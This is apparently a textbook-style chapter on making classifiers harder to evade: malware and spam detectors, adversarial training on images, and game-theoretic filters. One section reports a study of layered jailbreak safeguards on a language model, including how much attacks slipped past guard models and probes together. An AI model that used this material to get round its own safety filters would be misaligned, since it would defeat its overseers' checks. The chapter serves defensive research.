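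Penalising the sum of absolute weights tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The resulting sparse classifiers suit phones and other small devices because they need less memory and time, but they rely on few features and so are easier to evade by changing a few. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed penalising a weighted mix of the largest absolute weight and the sum. They tested this compromise on spam and malicious PDF files against an attacker who changed as few features as possible. The classifier that penalised only the largest weight was the most secure, while the mixed penalty gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights.

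The PDF test also exposed a weakness in measuring evenness. Here the group measured it more simply, as the average absolute weight divided by the largest. By this measure, the classifier with the mixed penalty was less even than a standard support vector machine, yet it was harder to evade. The measure counted every weight, but some weights could not help the simulated attacker evade detection because it could only add keywords to a file.

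Sparsity can become a defence when the attacker makes small changes to every feature. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) protected a classifier of handwritten digits against such changes by first converting each image to a sparse form, rather than by making the weights sparse.

### An Android malware detector

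The largest test of even weights in this line of work used Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps light enough to run on a phone. Drebin extracts yes-or-no features from an app's code and its manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. These features include whether the app requests permission to send text messages and whether it contains a particular network address. A linear support vector machine then uses them to classify the app.

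In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) changed only one part of the training, keeping every weight between a lower and an upper limit. They called this version Sec-SVM. The limits have much the same effect as penalising the largest weight, but they preferred limits because a designer can set tighter ones for features that are easy to change. In the experiments, they used the same two limits for every feature. They chose these limits by cross-validation, based mostly on ordinary detection and partly on detection under simulated attack.

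The data comprised 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, the group trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, and allowed each detector to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake. For comparison, they averaged 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80% of the examples and half the features, which combines bagging with random feature subsets.

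Without an attack, the averaged detector did best, finding over 96% of the malicious apps, and Sec-SVM did slightly worse than the standard detector. When the attacker knew every weight, changing two features cut the standard detector's detection rate to 60%, while cutting Sec-SVM's rate that far took 15 changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5 times. The averaged detector's largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for the standard detector and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

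Sec-SVM also changed which alterations worked best for the attacker. The tuning had allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app, so the best attack mostly removed features, while against the other two detectors it mostly added them. Removing features is harder in practice because taking out a permission or a system call may break the malware, whereas an attacker can add code that never runs.

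Spreading weight evenly across features did not help against an attacker who could make many changes. The simulated malware then had almost the same features as harmless apps, and no learning algorithm can separate inputs that look identical to it. Demontis and colleagues concluded that designers also need features that are hard to manipulate. But a version of Sec-SVM that used only the manifest, whose features the simulated attacker could not remove, detected markedly less malware even without an attack. The study left out apps that encrypt all their code, which defeat any detector that examines an app without running it.

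### Does an attacker have to defeat every classifier?

Before 2010, several researchers had argued that combining classifiers is safer than using one because an attacker has to defeat more than one of them. Biggio and colleagues found no clear theory or evidence for this claim. Some biometric systems that combined several traits were already counterexamples, because an impostor could fool them by faking only one. Whether the claim holds depends on how the designer combines the classifiers' outputs.

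It doesn't hold for averaging. If an attack brings one detector's score down to −3 and leaves the other's at +1, the average is −1 and the input passes, even though one of the detectors would have flagged it. The averaged spam filters were more robust because averaging changed their weights, and the spammer still had only one linear filter to beat. (The one-and-a-half-class systems in the next section combine classifiers for a different reason, to check whether an input resembles known examples of a class.)

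Under an "any alarm" rule, the system flags an input if at least one detector does, so the attacker must get the same input past all of them. An earlier experiment by the Cagliari group found some evidence that this rule made a spam filter harder to evade. But any single detector can also cause a false alarm. Seven detectors that each flag 5% of legitimate inputs would together flag about 30% if their false alarms were independent.

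How much protection the rule adds depends on whether the detectors miss the same attacks. If two detectors miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss the same attack with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when their errors coincide. All three figures assume a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who knows both detectors will look for inputs that both miss, however rare those are in the collection.

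### Layered safeguards around language models

Operators of language models often combine several safeguards in this way against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They hope that one safeguard will catch what another misses. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody had measured whether any two such safeguards miss different attacks.

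They tested seven safeguards:

- a filter for text that the language model finds improbable
- a simpler statistical test for odd text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses as harmful or not
- two probes, which are linear classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
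- a procedure that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a response from the majority

The main tests used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. An automated grader classified each attack as a success or failure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse when they say safeguards overlap. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each. The second is whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, the quantity that the formula for joint misses requires. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

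When attacks are prepared separately, the correlation between two safeguards means little on its own, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the model several times with no safeguard and used the average correlation between those runs, 0.62, as a baseline. The 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of these pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, which is much less than the baseline varied between runs. Pairs with the guard model had correlations near zero because it blocked almost everything.

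So the safeguards did not fail independently, but the study found no sign that any two shared a weakness beyond some requests being easier to succeed with. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards. The conclusion held when one of the authors relabelled many of the responses by hand. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily, too few attacks succeeded to measure the correlations reliably.

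When every safeguard was given the same 800 attack prompts, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both behaved exactly like the unprotected model. That is why they had a correlation of 1, which would normally suggest an identical weakness. The other statistical test blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. In a system that combined all seven safeguards, only three would have done much against an attacker who had adapted to them.

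Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled system and compared the results with predictions based on the separate tests. They predicted a successful attack if the request had got past every safeguard individually, and a false refusal if any safeguard had caused one by itself.

| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
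| Successful attacks, six without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| False refusals, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| False refusals, six without the guard model | 56% | 82% |

The guard model alone let through 3%, so adding the other six safeguards brought almost no detectable improvement. Those six together did better than the best of them alone, which let through 65%, but the improvement was less than half of what would be expected from testing them separately. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

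The false refusals come from 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The unprotected model refused 8 of the 100. Testing the safeguards separately underestimated false refusals because safeguards can interact. The combined system refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to the two safeguards that alter how the model generates its answer.

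Even the guard model's good result depended on the attack. Against a second family of attacks, which tried far fewer prompts, it let through 19% instead of 3%. That family succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the unprotected model, so the guard model seems to have done little to stop it, although the two figures come from separate runs.

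## Training on anticipated attacks

Spreading weight evenly across features makes a filter harder to evade, and it doesn't require knowing what evasive emails look like. A designer who does know, or is willing to guess, can build that information into the training, either as a probability distribution or as simulated attacks added to the training data. Attackers can adapt after the classifier is trained, so the guess can go out of date as soon as the classifier is in use.

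### Allowing for attacks nobody has seen

*Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) presents a design method mainly for generative classifiers, which estimate how the inputs of each class are distributed and label a new input by comparing the two estimates. The likelihood ratio from the biometric study is one such rule.

The ratio of legitimate to malicious density can be large even where there is almost no training data. If legitimate inputs are rare in a region and malicious ones are rarer still, the classifier accepts any input there on very little evidence, which helps attackers who look for unusual inputs.

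The 2011 method treats the malicious class as a mixture of the malicious inputs collected so far and attacks that have not yet appeared:

p(x | malicious) = (1 − s) p_observed(x) + s p_attack(x)

Here s is the share of attacks the designer assumes. A designer with no better idea of the attacks can give them a uniform density over the feature space.

For example, a classifier might read a single score between 0 and 1 and accept when the ratio of legitimate to malicious density is at least 10. At a score where the legitimate density is 0.5 and the observed malicious density is 0.01, the ratio is 50 and the classifier accepts. Now suppose anticipated attacks make up 10% of the malicious density and are spread uniformly, with a density of 1 everywhere on this range. The malicious density becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, the ratio falls to 4.6, and the classifier rejects. At another score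 with the same observed malicious density but a legitimate density of 5, the ratio is 46 and the classifier still accepts. Because the malicious density can no longer fall below 0.1, the classifier accepts only where the legitimate density is at least 1, which means where legitimate data are common.

The share s controls the tradeoff between security and accuracy. At 4%, the classifier would still accept the first input, and at 50% it would reject even the second, whose ratio drops to 9.9. Every region that the classifier rejects to stop attackers also contains some legitimate inputs. For example, if legitimate inputs have a density of 0.5 over a tenth of the range, rejecting that region rejects 5% of them. Past data cannot determine the right value of s, because s describes attacks that have not happened.

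Biggio and colleagues tried the method on biometric identity verification and spam filtering. For biometrics, they compared it with an extended likelihood ratio rule that Rodrigues and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*. The extended rule requires the designer to make more assumptions, because it takes into account the quality of each submitted sample and how secure the check on each trait is. If those assumptions are right, the rule concentrates protection where fakes will occur. However, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues noted in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that much of the evidence at the time assumed perfect fakes, and the 2016 tests showed that a rule built on that assumption can perform badly against real ones.

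A uniform density works better for a few scores than for thousands of words. Suppose a filter reads 1,000 words, each occurring independently in 5% of legitimate emails. A typical legitimate email then has a probability of about 2⁻²⁸⁶, while the uniform density gives every combination of words a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With the same 10% share and the same threshold, the uniform part begins to matter only for emails that contain around 218 of the 1,000 words, compared with 50 in a typical legitimate email. A spammer who alters a dozen words stays far below that number. For text, the designer therefore has to describe the expected attacks more closely or apply the method to a few summary scores.

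### Enclosing the legitimate class

In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) aimed for a similar boundary without assuming any particular attack. An ordinary two-class algorithm minimises errors on its training data, so it can label a region with no training data legitimate without increasing those errors. A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single class and rejects anything unlike them. When trained on legitimate inputs, it rejects inputs in these empty regions, but it doesn't use the designer's information about malicious inputs and makes more mistakes on ordinary data.

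The one-and-a-half-class system combines two-class and one-class classifiers. Three classifiers score each input: a two-class one, a one-class one trained on legitimate inputs, and a one-class one trained on malicious inputs. A fourth classifier, also one-class, takes these three scores as input and is trained only on the scores of legitimate inputs. The system therefore accepts an input only if its three scores together resemble those of legitimate inputs.

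The group tested the system on 5,000 emails, using 500 words as features, and on 2,000 PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. They measured average detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. One simulated attacker knew the whole system, while another trained a substitute on a fifth as much data. On unaltered spam, the combined system matched the two-class classifier, while the one-class classifiers did very badly. As the spammer altered more words, the two-class classifier's detection rate dropped sharply and the combined system's fell more slowly. On PDF files, the combined system did slightly worse than the two-class classifier when there was no attack, but under attack it did much better than any of the others.

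These results may overstate how hard the system is to evade. The simulated attacker followed the gradient of the score, which passes through two layers of the radial functions that can leave such a search stuck in flat regions. The group dropped the mimicry term this time and started the search from several points instead, which they expected to have much the same effect, but the search may still have gotten stuck.

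### Why a fixed set of simulated attacks fails

A more direct approach is to simulate some attacks, label them malicious, add them to the training data and retrain. The retrained classifier should catch those attacks, but the attacker can work out new ones against it.

Suppose the designer of the six-word filter adds emails with "pr1ze" to the spam in the training data. Retraining might keep the bias of −2.5 and produce weights of +1 for "prize", +5 for "free" and +1 for "click". An email that contains only "free" and "click" now scores 5 + 1 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the filter catches it. But the spammer can still evade the filter with one change. If the spammer restores "prize" and writes "fr3e" instead, the score is 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the email passes. If the designer adds this second disguise to the training data, the next filter can classify all of the data correctly by relying on "click".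 The training data favor spreading the weight across the three words only when they contain all three one-word disguises. The even filter from the previous section, with +2 on each of the three words, catches all three disguises with a score of 1.5.

A designer can list every single change to six words. But a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can move up to 8 levels in either direction, there are about 17³⁰⁷² altered versions. Nobody can train on them all, so the designer has to choose, and which versions are most damaging depends on the classifier's current state. Training on attacks computed in advance against another classifier doesn't solve the problem. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had trained networks this way, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) objected in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this is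 not an effective defence against someone who computes the attack on the network itself.

### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training answers this by recomputing the attacks throughout training, so that the classifier always learns from the most damaging inputs found for its current state. The designer first fixes a perturbation set S, which contains all the changes that the classifier should withstand. For images, S usually allows each brightness value to move by at most ε. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

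minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is the designer's. (This makes it a zero-sum game, a subject of the next section.) The game of Globerson and Roweis had the same form, but there the opponent's best deletions took no search to find. A neural network offers no such shortcut, so the inner maximum has to be approximated.

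The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy had introduced in 2014, approximates it in one step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method moves every brightness value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues used several smaller steps instead, an attack known as projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, they set ε to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

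1. Move each image to a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient and shift every brightness value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until seven shifts are complete. This is the inner loop.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels. This is one step of the outer loop. Then take the next batch and attack the adjusted network.

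Danskin's theorem explains why step 5 can make progress even though changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. If the loss is smooth and the inner loop finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

The inner loop may also miss the worst attack. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all similar. They conjectured that a network robust to this attack is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment is evidence that the inner loop comes close to the worst attack, but it isn't proof, because the searches could all have missed a rare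 and much more damaging change.

Network size mattered more in training against attacks than in ordinary training. A robust boundary has to keep a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side, so it is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the multi-step attack.

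### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues' large network, trained in the ordinary way, classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. It also classified 86.0% correctly when the images had been altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy of the network. The difference between 86.0% and 45.8% shows how much an attacker gains by recomputing the attack for the adversarially trained network.

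Since 2020 researchers have had a shared leaderboard, *RobustBench*, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and accepts lower figures from outside researchers who find a stronger attack. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 entry by year of publication, leaving out years without an improvement. All figures are for changes of up to 8 levels. The 2018 row is Mądry and colleagues' method, as listed in an early version of RobustBench.

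| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Much of the gain came from more training images. The 2020 entry used additional data, and the same architecture reached only 57.14% without it. Later entries trained on images from generative models.

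Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 98 robust networks in this category in July 2026, and none was from after 2024. It ranks the network MeanSparse first, with 75.28%, while Croce and colleagues' table ranks it second, with 73.10%. Their table is meant to show the lowest figure anyone has established for each network, so a stronger attack may explain the difference.

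Research since then has largely tried to improve fairly small networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained networks and reports a gain of 4.99% for a small one against a combination of attacks. On a mid-sized network, the rival add-ons from 2025 and 2026 that it compares had robust accuracies between 48% and just over 50% under the most damaging test. Networks of that size take much less compute to train than the leaders on the scoreboard, so these figures are weak evidence of the best achievable result.

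The last two rows of the table suggest that robust networks now lose only about one point of ordinary accuracy. Bunzel argues that such comparisons understate the loss, because ordinary networks have improved too. The best of them gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, 5.9 points more than the most robust network in his collection. That gap reflects better architectures as well as the effect of adversarial training. Compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, robust networks lost 7.6 points on average, though this average includes many older and weaker entries. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the loss. The best such combination on the scoreboard gets 95.19% of unaltered images right, with a robust accuracy of 69.71%. For some data, part of the loss is provably unavoidable, as a later section explains.

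### An estimated ceiling

The 2024 record came from a study of whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula is

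L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formulas showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous best. Using more computation raised the score to 73.71%.

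The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even matching human accuracy, which the study also puts at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best network used a little over 10²¹, so this prediction extends the fitted curve by a factor of almost a billion, and the exact figures deserve little trust. The weaker conclusion that present methods improve far too slowly for scale alone to close the gap depends much less on the details of the curve.

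To find out why any loss would remain, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

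The three judges were a small sample and, as members of the research team, had a stake in the result. They also misjudged some of the same images before the attack, so the attack does not explain all their errors. Still, images that fool people and the network in the same way are good evidence that the perturbation set allows some changes that are too large. If a change of 8 levels can turn an image of a horse into an image of something else, a network that still labels it "horse" is wrong, but the benchmark counts it as correct. The same problem arises if a spam filter's designer requires robustness to so many word changes that the altered message may contain none of the original sales pitch.

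### Cheaper training and what it misses

A ten-step inner loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Designers can save computation by choosing the network's size and the amount of data well. They estimate that halving the network's size takes about 10% more training computation but reduces the computation needed each time the network is used.

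The other way to reduce computation is to shorten the inner loop, but this can destroy the defence. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step attack with a large ε overfit to it. They learn to handle the narrow range of altered images it produces but remain defenceless against attacks that take several smaller steps. The danger is smaller when ε is small, because the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation set and one step ends close to where several would. This fits the RobustBench figures, where a fast method from 2020 reaches 43.21% with a small network, nearly as much as Mądry and colleagues' method reaches with a larger one.

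*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how abruptly the protection can disappear. It compares ten-step training with a cheaper method, FreeAT, on the same small network, using AutoAttack:

| Largest change to each brightness value | FreeAT | Ten-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 40.23% | 46.95% |
| 12 levels | 28.04% | 33.30% |
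| 16 levels | 0.00% | 22.29% |

Testing one-step training only at 8 and 12 levels would not have revealed that its score drops to zero at 16. The same work proposes a correction. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, one-step training scored 0% at 32 levels without the correction and 3.46% with it. Ten-step training scored 4.13%. The correction prevented the collapse, but no method was of much use against changes that large.

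### Attacks outside the perturbation set

More steps in the inner loop help the network withstand the changes in S but offer no assurance about changes outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and its robust accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit. However, the network kept considerable resistance when they limited the Euclidean distance of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so some protection can carry over to a different kind of limit.

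Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on other changes. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of image damage, but that average can hide a large drop on one kind.

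The first response is to test more widely. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all designed to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It attacks them under that measure of distance and two others, on the grounds that tests under a single measure hide a network's worst failures. A designer who finds such a failure can enlarge the perturbation set and retrain, but robustness to a larger set is harder to learn. When training used ten-step attacks, doubling the per-pixel limit from 8 to 16 intensity levels cut robust accuracy by more than half.

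## The contest as a game between designer and attacker

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for every change in the perturbation set, as if each change had no drawback for the attacker and the attacker wanted only to cause errors. But spammers want to sell something, and rewriting an email takes effort and can make the pitch less persuasive. A spammer will do it only as long as getting past the filter outweighs these drawbacks. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets a designer account for them.

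### Making disguise too expensive

The designer chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to change inputs. These choices are their strategies, and each pair of strategies gives each player a payoff, which can be negative. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it before responding.

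Suppose a filter gives each email a score and blocks those above a threshold T. All spam scores 5, and legitimate mail scores anywhere from 0 to 4 with equal probability. If the spammer didn't alter any emails, a threshold of 4 would separate the two perfectly. But the spammer earns 3 cents for each email that gets through, and lowering an email's score costs 1 cent per point. Lowering the score to T costs 5 − T cents, so the spammer profits whenever T is above 2. To deter the spammer, the designer must set T just below 2, which blocks about half of all legitimate mail.

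Any threshold from 2 up to just under 4 is a bad choice because it blocks legitimate mail and stops no spam. A designer who moves first can either deter the spammer or leave the threshold at 4 and let the spam in. If there is as much spam as legitimate mail, deterrence is better only when a missed spam email harms the designer more than half as much as a false alarm.

Now suppose that lowering the score costs 2 per unit. Evading the filter then costs the spammer 2 × (5 − T), so a threshold just below 3.5 is enough to deter them, and it blocks only 12.5% of legitimate mail. Doubling the cost of lowering the score cuts the false alarms needed for deterrence by three quarters, which is a good reason to look for features that are hard to manipulate.

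The order of moves matters too. Suppose the designer thinks deterrence is worth the false alarms, but both players must choose without seeing the other's choice. With the threshold just below 2, the spammer has no reason to disguise the spam, so it stays at 5. The designer would then do better to raise the threshold to 4, which blocks the same spam with no false alarms. But at 4, the spammer gains from disguise again. No pair of fixed strategies is stable, so an equilibrium would need random choices, a subject of the next section. Deterrence works only if the designer can commit to the low threshold, even though it looks far too strict because no spam in the mailbox scores near it.

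### A filter that expects the cheapest disguise

In their 2004 paper, Dalvi and colleagues worked out one round of this game for naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filters. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so the log odds that an email is spam are a sum with one term per feature:

log [P(spam|x) / P(legitimate|x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|spam) / P(xᵢ|legitimate)]

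The filter flags the email when this sum exceeds a threshold that depends on how much the designer loses from each kind of error. It therefore works much like the linear filters in earlier sections.

Each change costs the attacker something and lowers the email's score by a certain amount. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through, and makes them only if their total cost is below the gain from delivery. For example, the email with "prize", "free" and "click" scores 4.5 on the original six-word filter. Disguising "prize" lowers the score by 5 points, and so does inserting "report", "agenda" and "seminar" together. If a misspelt "prize" puts off enough buyers to cost the spammer 3, while each inserted word costs 0.5, the three insertions are the cheapest disguise at 1.5 in total, even though they change more words.

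When there are many features and some take more effort to change than others, finding the set of changes that evades the classifier with the least effort is a knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps and built up the answer one feature at a time. This method gets as close to the exact answer as the designer wants.

A designer who knows the prices can make the same calculation. The attacker changes only spam, so the designer only has to recompute how probable each email is as spam:

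P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), summed over every x that the attacker would send as x′

An email with all six words scores −0.5, so the ordinary filter lets it through. But this spammer would produce the same email by adding the other three words to one with "prize", "free" and "click". Because that original email is common in spam, the adjusted filter includes its probability when calculating how likely spam is to contain all six words. The filter then flags the email unless legitimate emails with all six words are also common.

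The main test used 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam email delivered and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced with a synonym. In a third version of the attack, the spammer instead lost 0.1 points for each added character. The table shows the results when the designer lost ten times as much for a false alarm as for a missed spam email.

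| Attack | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adjusted filter | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam emails under one pricing and all but four under the other. The adjusted filter did as well as the ordinary one does without an attack. False alarms fell because the adjusted filter stops flagging suspicious emails that a spammer could have disguised for less than 20. Such an email probably isn't spam, since a spammer would have disguised it.

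That reasoning leaves a gap because the formula gives such an email zero probability of being spam, so the adjusted filter would let through blatant spam from a sender who didn't bother to disguise it. The missing entries in the first row of the table would show how much this matters.

The filter is a best response to one particular spammer, who knows every detail of the ordinary filter and believes the designer is still using it. The designer has to know just as much about the spammer, including the cost of every possible change to an email and the value of a delivered one. Dalvi and colleagues expected that each side could at least roughly guess the other's figures.

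The game also ran for several rounds in the version where each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by a fixed amount, and it never settled. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, and after retraining, the filter no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail because so much spam contains them. The spammer then drops them, the next filter learns that they are typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to using them. The designer's payoff alternated between two values, but the adjusted filter did better than an ordinary one in every round.

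Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute a Nash equilibrium, because there are too many strategies to compare. Even six yes-or-no features allow 64 different emails, and a filter can label each in two ways, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible filters, or about 18 billion billion.

### Two costs and a simultaneous choice

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, made the equilibrium computable by narrowing the choices. The designer picks the weights w of a linear classifier, and the attacker shifts the features of each email by any amount, including fractions of a word. Both choose at the same time. Each player's cost is a loss plus a penalty, and in the version based on logistic regression the two costs are

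designer: Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ g(x′ᵢ))) + (ρ_D / 2) ‖w‖²

attacker: Σ kᵢ log(1 + exp(g(x′ᵢ))) + (ρ_A / 2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of n training emails, x′ᵢ is the altered version, g is its score, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The factors cᵢ and kᵢ set how much each email matters to each player. The designer's loss is large when the score is on the wrong side of zero, while the attacker's is large whenever the score is high, because the filter then blocks the email. The designer's penalty discourages large weights. The attacker's penalty discourages changing emails, and ρ_A sets how strongly.

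These two costs are not opposites. The "attacker" stands for everyone who sends mail, including honest senders, and both players want legitimate mail to be delivered. Their interests conflict over spam, but the spammer's gain still differs from the designer's loss, because the spammer wants sales and the email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. Disguising spam also takes effort, which hurts the spammer without helping the provider. A designer who assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible will prepare for changes that no spammer would find worthwhile.

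Under fairly mild conditions, such as convex losses, this game has at least one Nash equilibrium. If it has several, the players can't tell which one the other has in mind. When the designer plays one equilibrium and the attacker another, either may end up with an arbitrarily high cost. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. The two losses must have the same curvature, as the two logistic losses above do, and the penalties must be strong enough. If every email counts equally, the second condition is simply

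ρ_D × ρ_A ≥ 1

If changing emails is easy for the attacker, with ρ_A at 0.1, then ρ_D has to be at least 10, which keeps the weights small. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer claimed uniqueness under looser conditions in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The new condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. In tests, the search still reached the same solution every time when the product ρ_A ρ_D was as low as a quarter. Well below that, some runs ended at different equilibria or didn't converge.

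Brückner and colleagues tested the method on four email collections, training each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and has a maximum of 1. In the first experiment, the senders either left their emails unchanged or altered them according to their equilibrium strategy.

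| Collection | Ordinary filter, no changes | Equilibrium filter, no changes | Ordinary filter, attacked | Equilibrium filter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, preparing for an attack worsens performance by 0.033 if none comes and improves it by only 0.013 if one does. By this measure alone, preparing is worthwhile only if an attack is more than about 70% likely. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

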